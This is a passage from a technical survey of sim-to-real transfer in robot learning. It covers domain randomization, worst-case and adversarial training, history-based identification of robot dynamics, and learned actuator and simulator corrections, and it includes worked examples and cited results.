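If $b$ is unknown, randomized training picks the $k$ that minimizes the expected squared error. Starting from $x=1$, this is

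$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-bk)^2\big]=1-2k\,\mathbb{E}[b]+k^2\,\mathbb{E}[b^2]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives

$$k=\frac{\mathbb{E}[b]}{\mathbb{E}[b^2]}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[b]}{\mathbb{E}[b]^2+\mathrm{Var}(b)}$$

Suppose $b$ is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 1/12, so $k=1/1.083=0.923$. If the real robot has $b=1$, 7.7 percent of the error remains after each step. Widening the range to 0.2 to 1.8 keeps the mean at 1 but raises the variance to 0.213. This weakens the controller by lowering $k$ to 0.824, so 17.6 percent of the error remains after each step on the same robot.

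This happens because a strong actuator responds more to any change in $k$. At $k=1$, the weakest robot in the first range corrects only half its error and the strongest overshoots by half. Lowering $k$ by 0.01 cuts the strongest robot's overshoot by 1.5 percentage points and adds only 0.5 points to the weakest robot's remaining error. The average keeps improving as $k$ falls to 0.923. Conservative policies arise in much the same way, because uncertainty about the robot favours weaker commands when a command that is too strong does more harm than one that is too weak.

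The table gives the percentage of the error left after one step, with a minus sign for overshoot.

| Controller | $k$ | $b=0.5$ | $b=1$ | $b=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, estimate exactly 1 | 1.000 | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| Calibrated, estimate 1.05 | 0.952 | 52 | 4.8 | −43 |
| Calibrated, estimate 0.8 | 1.250 | 38 | −25 | −88 |
| Randomized, 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.923 | 54 | 7.7 | −38 |
| Randomized, 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.824 | 59 | 17.6 | −24 |

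A calibrated controller uses an estimate $\hat b$ and sets $k=1/\hat b$. On the robot with $b=1$, it leaves an error of $|1-1/\hat b|$. This is smaller than the first randomized controller's 7.7 percent if $\hat b$ is between 0.929 and 1.083, or at most about 7 percent too low or 8 percent too high. The calibrated controller beats the second randomized controller if the estimate is at most 15 percent too low or 21 percent too high. A cruder measurement is therefore still useful when the engineer knows less at the outset.

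These thresholds depend on the real robot's value of $b$. At $b=1.083$, the first randomized controller happens to remove the entire error, so no estimate can improve on it. The thresholds depend much less on the choice to count the error after only one step, since minimizing the squared error summed over all later steps would raise $k$ only from 0.923 to about 0.935.

### Average case and worst case

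Instead of the average, training can maximize the score on the worst robot in a set $\Xi$ of possible ones:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ J(\theta,\xi)$$

For the one-line controller, average-case design is more conservative than worst-case design, the reverse of what control engineers usually expect. The worst-case gain balances the two ends of the range, $k=2/(b_{\min}+b_{\max})$. This gain is 1 for both ranges above, which is perfect for the robot with $b=1$.

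Training for the average can fail on rare extremes. Suppose 99 percent of robots have $b=1$ and 1 percent have $b=3$. Averaging gives a gain of $k=0.944$, which leaves 5.6 percent of the error after each step on an ordinary robot. On the rare robot, each step overshoots and increases the error by 83 percent. The worst-case gain of 0.5 leaves half the error on both, so it is safe on the rare robot but corrects ordinary robots more slowly. A fall in simulation only ends the episode, so average-case training may produce a walking policy that falls on a few unusual robots if it walks better on the rest.

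One way to train for the worst case is to add an opponent. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a second network learns to push the simulated robot off balance while the policy learns to withstand it, because the paper treats modelling errors as extra forces. Muratore and colleagues note that an unrestricted opponent can always make the task impossible, so the opponent needs a sensible limit. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) criticizes earlier adversarial methods for assuming that the engineer has already chosen the set of possible disturbances well. If the set is too large, the opponent can choose conditions that no real robot would meet.

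*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) uses an objective between average and worst-case performance. Its algorithm draws many parameter sets, runs the policy once in each, and updates the policy's weights using only the worst-scoring fraction of episodes, such as the worst 10 percent. Using every episode gives the average objective, and using fewer moves it towards the worst case. Training was unstable when the fraction was small from the start, so the algorithm uses all the episodes for the first few iterations.

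In a test on a simulated one-legged hopper, policies trained at a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell when the mass was even slightly different. A policy trained on masses spread around 6, with a standard deviation of 1.5, hopped well at almost every mass tested and lost almost no performance at any of them. Robustness can therefore come with very little loss if one way of moving suits every robot in the range. In the one-line example, each value of $b$ requires a different $k$, so some loss is unavoidable. The hopper test was also favourable because torso mass was varied in both training and testing.

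Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compare the approaches mathematically. They consider linear systems, with a cost that grows with the square of the error and of the command, and estimate the parameters from $N$ experiments. For the randomized controller, their upper bound on the extra cost includes the term

$$2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(V H\big)$$

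where $V$ is the variance of the randomization distribution and $H$ measures how sensitive the cost is to an error in each parameter. A wide range is expensive only for parameters that matter to the task. If the engineer narrows the ranges as the estimates improve, the extra cost falls in proportion to $1/N$, as it does for a controller that simply trusts the estimate. The bound for worst-case design also falls as $1/N$ but is larger, and Fujinami and colleagues suspect, without having proved it, that the difference is real.

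Trusting the estimate is riskier when data are scarce. In one of their examples, the error grows by 5 percent per step without control, and the objective penalizes strong commands. An engineer who estimates the growth at 1 percent will choose $u=-0.0424x$. The error then shrinks by about 3 percent per step in the model but grows by 0.8 percent on the real system, even though the estimated coefficient, 1.01 instead of 1.05, is less than 4 percent off. The 7 to 8 percent margin in the earlier example therefore does not hold in general. A system that is unstable on its own can need a much better estimate if its controller does only just enough to stabilize it. In numerical experiments, the randomized and worst-case controllers both stabilized a similar system with less data than the controller that trusted the estimate.

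### Coverage and the cost of wide ranges

Randomization can only prepare a policy for robots similar to those sampled in training. Cha and colleagues express this condition, called coverage, in terms of torque. Changing any simulator parameter has the same effect as adding extra torque at the joints. For transfer to succeed, at least one of the available parameter settings must produce the extra torque that accounts for the difference between the real robot and the nominal model.

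A policy may still work somewhat outside its training range because feedback corrects part of the error. The controller trained on 0.5 to 1.5 reduces the error for any $b$ up to 2.17. The calibrated controller with $k=1$ does so up to 2, so most of this tolerance comes from feedback and only a little from randomization. Above 2.17 the randomized controller's error grows with every step, and the engineer would not have seen this in training.

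*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) compares how policies trained with different kinds of variation walked a real quadruped across the side of a slope, a test of terrain rather than of the robot's own dynamics. A policy trained without randomization fell in nine of ten trials. A policy trained on varied slopes could cross. One trained with varied friction and some varied robot properties fell in some trials but not others, so varying those properties gave only partial protection against the change in terrain.

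A randomization range can also be centred on the wrong values. In *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) trained policies in one simulator and tested them in a second that stood in for reality. When they used the test scores to tune the centre and spread of the parameter distribution, a simulated hopper scored roughly twice as high as it had with their initial guess.

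Widening every range to guard against both problems forces the policy into a broader compromise. In an extreme case, an engineer who does not know which way the motor turns might let $b$ range from −1 to 1. Then $\mathbb{E}[b]=0$, so $k=0$ and the best controller does nothing. Cha and colleagues saw a milder effect in simulation, where TOCABI's forward-speed error was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with medium ones and 0.27 with wide ones.

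Wide ranges also make the policy harder to train. Muratore and colleagues note that the effort of estimating the average grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten independent parameters, only about one draw in a thousand falls in the middle half of all ten ranges, so nearly every simulated robot is unusual in at least one respect. Some draws may be physically implausible, and very low masses can make the simulation numerically unstable. Scores also become noisier, because a low reward may result from a bad command or a difficult robot. Cha and colleagues use a method that adds random torques at the joints. To reduce this confusion, they include those torques in the input to the critic, a second network that predicts future reward and is needed only during training.

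Jakobi had warned that too much variation could stop reliable controllers from evolving. A common remedy is to introduce the variation gradually. *Keeping Jerk in Check* (2026), a study of legged robots on rough terrain, first trains a policy to convergence with idealized motors, then resumes training with extensive randomization and a delayed PD controller. OpenAI trained its 2019 Rubik's Cube hand, which He and Xu discuss, with randomization ranges that grew as the policy improved. Gradual widening helps a policy learn to handle a wide range of robots, but the finished policy still has to respond the same way to every robot in that range unless it can tell them apart by how they move.

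## How a policy with memory identifies the robot while it runs

A policy that keeps a record of recent motion can tell robots apart by how they respond to its commands. Identification then happens at run time instead of before training, so the engineer doesn't need to record data in advance.

One step of memory is enough to improve the one-line controller, in which a command $u$ changes the error from $x$ to $x+bu$ and the actuator strength $b$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The first command still has to suit the whole range. Once the joint has moved, however, the controller can compute

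$$b=\frac{x_1-x_0}{u_0},\qquad u_1=-\frac{x_1}{b}$$

and the second command removes all the remaining error. A memoryless controller can only apply the same gain of 0.923 again. After two steps it leaves 29 percent of the original error on the weakest robot and 15 percent on the strongest. Memory does not improve the first step. The second command will clear whatever error is left, so the best first gain is still 0.923.

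For some systems, a controller without memory cannot work. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers the system $x_{t+1}=ax_t+u_t$, where $a$ is either 1.1 or −1.1. The command $u_t=kx_t$ stabilizes the first case only if $k$ is between −2.1 and −0.1, and the second only if $k$ is between 0.1 and 2.1, so no single $k$ works for both. The rule $u_t=-0.21\,x_{t-1}$ stabilizes both. Without control, $x_{t+1}$ would equal $a^2x_{t-1}$, which has the same sign as $x_{t-1}$ in both cases, so subtracting a fraction of $x_{t-1}$ helps whichever value $a$ has. The rule doesn't involve computing $a$, which shows that a policy can benefit from memory without estimating any parameter.

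Real measurements are less informative than the example suggests. If a random disturbance of 0.02 is added to the first movement, the estimate of $b$ is off by about 0.02 for a starting error of 1 but by about 0.22 for a starting error of 0.1, because the disturbance is larger relative to the smaller command. A joint resting at its target provides no information about $b$. If a constant unknown force also acts on the joint, one movement gives one equation with two unknowns, so the controller needs a second movement with a different command. Moving more than the task requires can therefore improve later control, though it worsens performance in the meantime. Control theorists call this trade-off dual control. Fujinami and colleagues note that finding the best policy is generally intractable if the policy can depend on the history in any way, so practical methods restrict how the policy uses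 its history.

### Estimating the parameters explicitly

The most direct method, as in the scalar example, is to estimate the parameters and then choose a command to suit them. *Preparing for the Unknown* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) does this with two networks. The first, a universal policy, receives the simulator's true parameters along with the robot's state, so it can learn a different behaviour for each robot. The second estimates those parameters from the last three time steps, the minimum needed to observe an acceleration. At run time, these estimates replace the true values.

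The team first trained the estimator on motions that the universal policy produced with the true parameters. The policy performed much worse with the resulting estimates than with the true parameters. An early error in the estimate led to an unsuitable command, and the resulting motion was unlike any in the training data, so the next estimate was worse. To fix this, the team ran the policy on the estimator's own output, labelled the resulting motions with the true parameters, and trained the estimator again. After three to five rounds, the policy performed almost as well with the estimates as with the true parameters.

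All the tests were in simulation. In one, a one-legged hopper crossed a track with a friction coefficient of 0.9, except between 20 and 30 metres, where the friction was different. The estimator detected the change, and the hopper did better than one whose policy received a fixed value of 0.9. In another, a cart had to swing up a pole and balance it. When the pole's length and the mass at its tip were beyond the training range, the policy did better with estimated parameters than with the true ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that the estimator was switching between behaviours that the policy had already learned.

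The method estimated at most four unknowns at a time (for the cart, two physical parameters and two velocities) and did not deal with delay. A robot has many more parameters, and Ding (2021), in *Not Only Domain Randomization*, argues that estimating them all is ill-posed because changes in different parameters, such as link mass and joint friction, can cancel out in the robot's motion. Ding instead compresses the parameters into a short code and searches for the code that best predicts data from the new robot. Semage, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Aware System Identification with Universal Policies*, search for the parameter input that gives the universal policy the highest score, using 25 trials on a simulated stand-in for the real system. Neither method requires the estimate to match the true parameters, but both need trial data before the policy can adapt.

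### A recurrent policy that pushes a puck

A recurrent policy relies on its own memory instead of a separate estimator. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) uses an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network layer whose internal state carries over from one time step to the next. At each step, the layer combines its previous internal state with the robot's current state and the last command. Only the critic receives the true parameters. Training rewards only success at the task, so the policy can store whatever summary of the past helps it choose commands.

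A seven-joint Fetch arm had to push a puck to a random target on a table. A trial succeeded if the puck ended within 7 centimetres of the target. Training varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each link (0.25 to 4 times its default), the damping of each joint (0.2 to 20 times), the controller gains, the puck's mass and friction, sensor noise and the time between commands. The team compared four kinds of policy. The percentages below include standard errors.

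| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, randomized | 91 ± 3 | 89 ± 6 | 28 |
| Fed the last 8 states and commands, randomized | 87 ± 3 | 70 ± 10 | 20 |
| Memoryless, randomized | 83 ± 4 | 67 ± 14 | 12 |
| Memoryless, not randomized | 51 ± 5 | 0 | 10 |

Randomization made the clearest difference on the real arm. Of the policies without memory, the one trained with randomization succeeded in 8 of 12 trials and the one trained without it in none of 10. The recurrent policy's success rate was 22 points higher than that of the randomized policy without memory, but this lead is only about one and a half times the standard error, so it could be due to chance. Giving the policy eight past steps, about a third of a second, made almost no difference on the real arm.

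Peng and colleagues conclude that their policies are robust to "significant calibration error". They did little calibration, and their simulator was certainly inaccurate. When they sent the same target angles to the real and simulated arms, the shoulder, elbow and wrist followed clearly different paths. But they did not measure which parameters were wrong or by how much. Some ranges were as wide as 0.2 to 20 times the default, so the real values may well have been inside them.

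The result depended heavily on which quantities training varied. In further tests, success on the real arm fell from 89 to 29 percent when training kept the time between commands fixed. It fell to 25 percent when training left out sensor noise, 48 percent with fixed puck friction and 64 percent with fixed link masses. The experiment therefore supports robustness to errors in quantities that training varies, but not to calibration error in general. The recurrent policy also succeeded in 91 percent of trials when a packet of chips attached under the puck changed the contact surface, but training had varied puck friction.

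The task was also forgiving. A motion-capture system tracked the puck, the arm could correct a bad push, and real trials lasted twice as many steps as training episodes. The result shows that a policy can succeed at this task without precise calibration. The team expected more calibration to improve performance, but they did not train a policy in a calibrated simulator for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would help.

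### Learning to infer what a teacher receives

Rapid Motor Adaptation, or RMA, combines a separate estimator with a learned summary. Kumar, Fu and colleagues developed it for the Unitree A1, a 12 kg quadruped (*RMA*, 2021). They first train a teacher policy using 17 values that are available only in simulation. These describe the payload and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the floor friction and the local terrain height. An encoder network compresses them into eight numbers, which the policy receives along with the robot's state. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and policy together, so the eight numbers come to represent how the robot should change its behaviour, and two sets of conditions that call for the same gait can produce the same eight numbers.

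A student network then learns to produce the same eight numbers from the last 50 states and commands, or half a second of motion. The learning is supervised, with the simulator providing the correct numbers for every example. Like Yu and colleagues, the team collects motions while the policy runs on the student's own imperfect estimates. On the robot, the student replaces the encoder and updates the numbers 10 times a second, while the policy sends commands 100 times a second. The team also tried feeding the history directly into a single policy, but that policy walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation.

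They compared several policies in simulation, using slightly wider parameter ranges than in training and changing the parameters about once a second.

| Policy | Information about the robot and ground | Success (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized, memoryless | None | 62.4 |
| Explicit estimation | Estimates of the 17 values | 56.5 |
| RMA student | Eight-number code inferred from motion | 73.5 |
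| Teacher | Eight-number code from the true values | 76.2 |

The student recovered about 80 percent of the teacher's advantage over the memoryless policy. Estimating all 17 values gave worse results than using no estimates, which fits Ding's argument that such estimates are unreliable. But the frequent changes favoured methods that adapt quickly, and most properties of a robot's joints do not change every second.

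On the real A1, the full system carried loads of up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although it had trained with at most 6 kg. With the student switched off, the robot rarely fell but stopped moving forward at loads above 8 kg. The full system also crossed an oily plastic sheet, with plastic over the robot's feet, in 90 percent of runs. When the feet began to slip, two of the eight numbers changed and stayed changed while the robot was on the oil.

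These results are stronger evidence about payloads and floors than about joints, because training varied motor strength by only 10 percent and did not vary armature or joint friction. Even with the student switched off, the robot could walk on a wooden floor without any simulator calibration. The reward did not encourage speeds above 0.35 metres per second, so the test provides little evidence about whether calibration matters for faster motion.

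### How much performance identification costs

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, ask how much reward a policy loses by starting without knowledge of the robot. They represent the randomized simulator as a set of $M$ possible simulators, one of which matches the real robot exactly. A run lasts $H$ steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. Training is assumed to find the policy with the highest average reward over the whole set, and the policy may use its entire history. Its loss on the real robot is

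$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=V^*_{\text{real}}-V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

where $V^*_{\text{real}}$ is the expected total reward of the best policy for that robot, and $V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$ is that of the randomized policy. In the worst case the gap equals $H$.

The main assumption is that mistakes are reversible. In every simulator, a suitable policy can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. The gap is then at most of the order of

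$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$$

This gap grows roughly as the square root of $H$, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. If every pair of simulators also responds differently, by some minimum amount, to at least one command in one state, the gap grows only as a power of $\log H$. The policy can then identify the robot early and behave almost optimally from then on. A memoryless policy cannot identify the robot, so in the worst case it keeps losing reward at the same rate for the whole run and its gap grows in proportion to $H$.

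The proof uses only one fact about the trained policy, which is that it has the highest average reward over the simulators. Suppose that some policy with memory, perhaps one that tests the robot and rules out simulators, has a gap of at most $C$ on every simulator. Then the trained policy's average gap is also at most $C$, and its gaps over all $M$ simulators add up to at most $MC$. No gap can be negative, so the gap on the real robot is also at most $MC$. Chen and colleagues construct such a testing policy and bound its gap. They also prove that for any policy there is a set of simulators on which the gap is at least on the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$, so in general the gap must grow at least as fast as the square root of $H$.

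The bound explains why memory helps, but it is too loose to be of much practical use. Ten parameters with three possible values each give 59,049 simulators. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with $D$ as small as 1, the bound drops below the worst possible gap only after about $2\times10^{14}$ steps, or 130,000 years at 50 commands per second. For continuous parameters, a similar bound divides by the probability that a random draw lands close to the real robot. If "close" means within the middle half of each of the ten ranges, that probability is about one in a thousand, which makes the bound about a thousand times larger. Wide ranges therefore weaken the theoretical guarantee even for a policy with memory.

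Real robots break the assumptions in several ways. A robot that falls and damages itself, for example, cannot return to its earlier state. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between $M$ one-way doors, only one of which leads to a reward. The policy has to choose before it has any evidence, and after a wrong choice it earns nothing for the rest of the run, so its gap grows in proportion to $H$. A walking robot faces a similar problem if it must react to an unknown load in its first step and a wrong reaction makes it fall. The assumption that a robot can return to earlier states suits an arm better, because an arm can usually move back, although Peng's arm could not have retrieved a puck it had pushed off the table.

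The real robot may also lie outside the set, because a range is too narrow or the simulator lacks a mechanism such as play in the gears. Its parameters may change during a run as the motors warm up. Finally, the theory assumes that training finds the best possible policy, but actual training finds only a good one with limited memory.

### What recent policies infer

Work since 2025 supports the idea that these policies infer the combined effects of parameters more readily than their separate values. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) trained 1,000 teachers, each for a different simulated quadrotor (a drone with four propellers), then trained one recurrent student to imitate them all. The student has only 2,084 weights, yet it flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. The student was not trained to estimate any parameters. To fly well, it needs only combinations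 such as the ratio of thrust to weight, since doubling both leaves the acceleration unchanged. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the values in the network's memory, can recover this ratio.

The quadrotor policy adapts within milliseconds, fast enough to take control in mid-air. It also flew a quadrotor whose thrust-to-weight ratio was more than twice the highest in training. This is strong evidence that one policy can replace identifying each drone separately, but engineers had to design a training distribution that covered almost all realistic quadrotors.

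The learned code can also vary in an orderly way as the robot's dynamics change. *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a single factor scales all of a boat's inertia and damping. One number in the teacher's code moved steadily in one direction as this factor increased, and after a sudden change in the factor, the student's estimate settled in about a second. Only this factor varied, so the student did not have to distinguish its effects from those of other changes.

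A policy can confuse two parameters without harm if both require the same response. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, point out that a heavier payload and higher friction can both appear as resistance to acceleration. An encoder trained on parameter values, as in RMA, may give two such robots very different codes even though they move alike, and a small error in the inferred code can then change the commands greatly. Xu and colleagues instead train the encoder to give similar codes to motions from the same simulated robot and to spread the other codes apart. They prove an upper bound on lost performance that rises with the encoder's sensitivity to changes in the motion. In simulated benchmarks, their method outperformed encoders trained on parameters when the dynamics changed severely, including during a run and in properties that training had not varied.

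Explicit estimates can still help when they cover a few important quantities. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) combines a learned code with estimates of a legged robot's mass distribution. In simulation, with an 8 kg load on a beam 8 centimetres wide, using both succeeded in 95.3 percent of attempts, compared with 91.7 percent for the learned code alone. Across 49 combinations of load and beam width, using both averaged 96.5 percent, close to the 97.8 percent achieved with the true mass distribution. Kumar's poor result does not rule out explicit estimation, because that policy had to rely entirely on estimates of 17 values.

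A policy of this kind adapts only in ways that it learned in simulation. *FADA* (2026), a study of humanoid control, points out that the policy's weights stay fixed on the robot, so new information can affect the commands only through the mapping from inferred code to command learned in simulation. Even a correct inference doesn't help if training never taught a suitable response. The A1's 12 kg load shows that a policy can sometimes handle conditions well outside its training range, but training doesn't guarantee it.

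To handle payloads and floors outside the range, Dai, Yang and colleagues (*Beyond Domain Randomization*, 2026) record a real two-legged robot under the new conditions, use the data to correct a neural network that predicts its motion, and continue training the policy inside that network. They record the robot running several earlier versions of the policy, some with added noise, because a single policy would produce too few kinds of motion. The resulting policies could handle a payload of 80 percent of the robot's weight and an oiled floor.

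## Errors that no parameter setting can reproduce

Fitting parameters, randomizing them and inferring them at run time all work best if some parameter setting makes the simulator behave like the real robot. If the simulator's equations leave out a mechanism, there may be no such setting. The mismatch that remains even with the best setting is called structural error.

Suppose a joint has a constant Coulomb friction of 2 newton-metres, but the simulator models only viscous friction, $d\,\dot q$. Fitting $d$ to a recording at 1 radian per second gives $d=2$. With this value, the simulated friction is 8 newton-metres at 4 radians per second, four times the true value, and 0.2 newton-metres at 0.1 radians per second, a tenth of the true value. The fit is exact at the recorded speed, but the fitted value does not describe any property of the joint.

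Randomizing $d$ does not solve the problem, because the simulator holds $d$ fixed during an episode. A range of 0.5 to 20 includes the right value for each speed from 0.1 to 4 radians per second, but a joint with the right friction at one speed has the wrong friction at all the others. The policy therefore never trains on a joint like the real one. It also trains on joints that cannot exist, such as one with $d=20$, whose friction at 4 radians per second is 80 newton-metres, forty times the real value.

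### What simulators leave out

Adding a Coulomb term would fix this example, but other missing mechanisms are harder to write down. Many robot arms use harmonic drives, compact gearboxes in which a thin metal cup flexes as it turns. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* (Fey, Margolis and colleagues, 2025) lists their effects as nonlinear friction, lag and hysteresis, where hysteresis means that the torque depends on how the joint reached its present state. The usual joint equation uses one angle for both the motor and the link. In a flexible gearbox the two angles can differ, and no value of armature or damping can represent that difference.

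Backlash is the gap between gear teeth that the motor has to cross after a reversal before the link moves. A fixed delay models this poorly, because a slow motor takes longer to cross the gap and a joint that keeps turning one way never has to cross it.

Firmware can change how a motor behaves during a motion. The Unitree Z1 Pro arm that Fey and colleagues used enters a protective state when it draws too much power, so they capped the arm's total power in simulation to keep policies from triggering that state. Some robot legs drive the knee or ankle through rods that form a closed loop, and engineers often simplify this loop to an open chain of links.

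Simulators also simplify contact with the ground. Physics engines such as MuJoCo let a foot sink slightly into the floor and calculate the force from the depth. In the Unitree G1 humanoid model used in *Contact-UAN* (Fey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), raising the robot by 2 millimetres roughly halves the force on the foot, and tilting the foot by 2 degrees changes the supporting moment by about 45 percent. The depth that gives the right force is a property of the simulator, so measuring the real foot's height more precisely would not help.

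Fitting a model with the wrong structure still produces parameter values, but they can be badly wrong. Dai and colleagues trained policies in one physics engine and used a second, with a floor friction coefficient of 0.25, to stand in for reality. When they fitted friction by replaying recorded motion, they got 0.89, and a policy trained at that value failed every test. Differences in how the two engines calculate contact may have distorted the estimate, or the recordings may have contained too little slipping to estimate the friction accurately. The same procedure worked for a 15 kg payload, where the policy trained on the fitted mass succeeded 96 percent of the time.

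### Learning to correct the motors

If engineers cannot write the missing equation, they can train a neural network to approximate its effect. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues developed such a network, called the actuator network, for ANYmal because its motors drive the joints through springs. The network takes the recent history of a joint's position and velocity errors and outputs the joint's torque. It is trained on measured torques, then replaces the simulator's motor model while the policy trains.

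The method is still in use. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a network with three layers of 64 neurons on joint data from a walking Unitree Go1. They report that transfer was difficult before they added the network, but give no measurements of the difference.

Most commercial robots lack torque sensors, and motor current is a poor guide to the torque that leaves a harmonic drive. Fey and colleagues therefore developed the unsupervised actuator network, or UAN, which needs only joint angle measurements. It adds a corrective torque to the simulator's own:

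$$\min_{\pi}\ \big\|f_{\text{real}}(s,\tau)-f_{\text{sim}}\big(s,\ \tau+\pi(e)\big)\big\|$$

Here $s$ is the state, $\tau$ the torque command and $e$ the last 100 milliseconds of a joint's position and velocity errors. The functions $f_{\text{real}}$ and $f_{\text{sim}}$ give the next real and simulated states. Nobody knows the right correction $\pi(e)$ in advance, so the network learns it by reinforcement learning. The simulator starts from a recorded state and replays the recorded torques for 20 seconds. The reward is higher the closer the simulated joint angles stay to the real ones.

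To collect training data, the team drove the joints of the Z1 Pro arm one at a time with square and sine waves, for about 50 seconds per joint, then sent random torques to all the joints together for about 5 minutes. The same small network corrects every joint. When correcting a joint, it receives only that joint's errors as input, which keeps it from relying on chance correlations between joints in the recordings.

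The team then trained arm-only throwing policies with six versions of the simulator and ran them on the real arm. The UAN policy threw farthest, and its real throws were closest to the simulated ones. Two other versions, one with fitted friction, damping and armature and one with an actuator network trained on torques estimated from motor current, gave promising throws in simulation that transferred less well. The policy from the default simulator could not throw the ball. Randomizing PD gains, friction and armature produced unstable behaviour, even with an added module that identified the arm's dynamics at run time. These results are good evidence of structural error in the simulated arm, although the randomized policies were at a disadvantage because their parameter ranges surrounded the default values instead of the fitted ones.

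The error of the network trained on current stayed bounded over a 5-second throw but grew without limit when the simulator replayed the 5-minute recordings. UAN stayed accurate on both, probably because it had trained on long replays. Neither network had data from a leg pressing on the ground, where the load on a motor can change its friction.

*Contact-UAN* extends the method to walking data. If a replay starts with the simulated foot at the wrong depth, the contact force is wrong, and the network would learn to correct for the foot's position instead of the motor errors. Fey and colleagues solve this with an estimator, trained in simulation, that infers the foot's depth and tilt from the robot's joint and motion sensors. The correction network needs only 6.5 minutes of real walking data. It takes the last 60 milliseconds of each joint's errors and speeds and outputs a change to the target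 angle.

On the real G1, a running policy trained with the correction used 20 percent less torque than one trained without it, at similar speeds. The correction also reduced force error by 43 percent in a policy that pulled on a band with a commanded force. Policies rewarded for jumping higher transferred only when trained with the correction; the others failed on landing. Only the uncorrected policies had trained with randomization of the robot's own properties, so here a learned correction did better than randomization. But the team had not fitted the simulator's actuator parameters first, so the network may have partly been correcting ordinary errors in friction, armature or delay, which a procedure such as PACE could also have removed.

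Other recent work changes how the network learns or what it outputs. *NeuralActuator* (2026) uses a differentiable simulator to train the network on recorded poses. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) adapts UAN to robots driven by muscles. These robots have no commanded torque to correct, so the network outputs the full joint torque.

### Correcting the whole robot

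A network whose input covers only one joint at a time cannot represent an error that depends on the rest of the body. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a delta-action model, which takes the whole robot's state and the policy's command and outputs a change to the command. For example, if the simulated motors are too strong, the model learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot can jump no higher than the real one. The policy then trains further in the corrected simulator and runs on the real robot without the delta-action model.

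To compare corrections, the team recorded G1 motions in two other physics engines and replayed the commands in the training engine. The table gives the average error in body position, in millimetres, over one-second replays.

| Correction to the training engine | Recorded in IsaacSim | Recorded in Genesis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| Fitted parameters | 77.6 | 76.5 |
| Learned change to the next state | 68.1 | 50.2 |
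| Learned change to the command (ASAP) | 37.9 | 36.9 |

Fitting simulator parameters removed only 4 to 7 percent of the error, while ASAP removed more than half. The fit covered the body's mass and centre of mass and the PD gains, but not friction, armature or delay, so including those might have reduced the error further.

The network that changed the next state directly was less reliable than the one that changed the command. Over quarter-second replays from IsaacSim, it gave a larger position error than no correction. Policies trained with it completed 67 percent of the hardest motions in IsaacSim, while policies trained without correction completed them all. A change to the command still passes through the simulator's equations of motion, which limits how unrealistic the result can be.

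In simulation, a model for all 23 joints needed more than 400 recorded motions. Collecting that much data on the real robot was difficult because agile motions overheated the motors and damaged two robots. The team therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, where the G1 has a rod linkage, using 100 recorded motions and a motion-capture system. The average position error fell from 61 to 50 millimetres for a kick included in the data, and from 159 to 112 millimetres for a motion that was not. The ankle model helped beyond its training motions, but it cannot correct an error in the knees or hips. The real-robot experiment compared the result only with the policy before further training, so it does not show how well parameter fitting or more randomization would have worked.

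Dai and colleagues replace the whole simulator with a network and continue training their policy in it. The network predicts each state from the last 16 states and commands, and the team adapted it with about 30 minutes of real motion. In five real trials under each condition, the adapted policy succeeded four times with the 15 kg payload and five times on oil, while the original policy always failed. The team did not test the alternatives on the real robot. In simulation with the payload, fitting the mass gave a 96 percent success rate, compared with 97 percent for the adapted policy, so replacing the simulator brought little benefit when a parameter could describe the change.

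A fully learned simulator has no equations of motion to constrain its predictions outside its training data. When Dai and colleagues trained one on motion from a single policy, it predicted steady walking for another policy that immediately collapsed in the physics engine. With the same amount of data drawn from 320 policies instead of one, the normalized reward of the final policy rose from 0.15 to 0.90. Errors also accumulate over long predictions. Policies trained on 2-second predictions succeeded in 94 percent of low-friction tests, compared with 13 percent for those trained on 20-second predictions. To limit the effect of these errors, the method uses several prediction heads and penalizes the policy for entering states where they disagree.

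### Disturbances that stand in for unknown errors

The engineer can also leave the error unmodelled and train the policy to withstand disturbances in general. Modelling errors act like extra forces, so random force injection adds a random force to each degree of freedom at every simulated time step. The engineer only has to choose the size of the forces.

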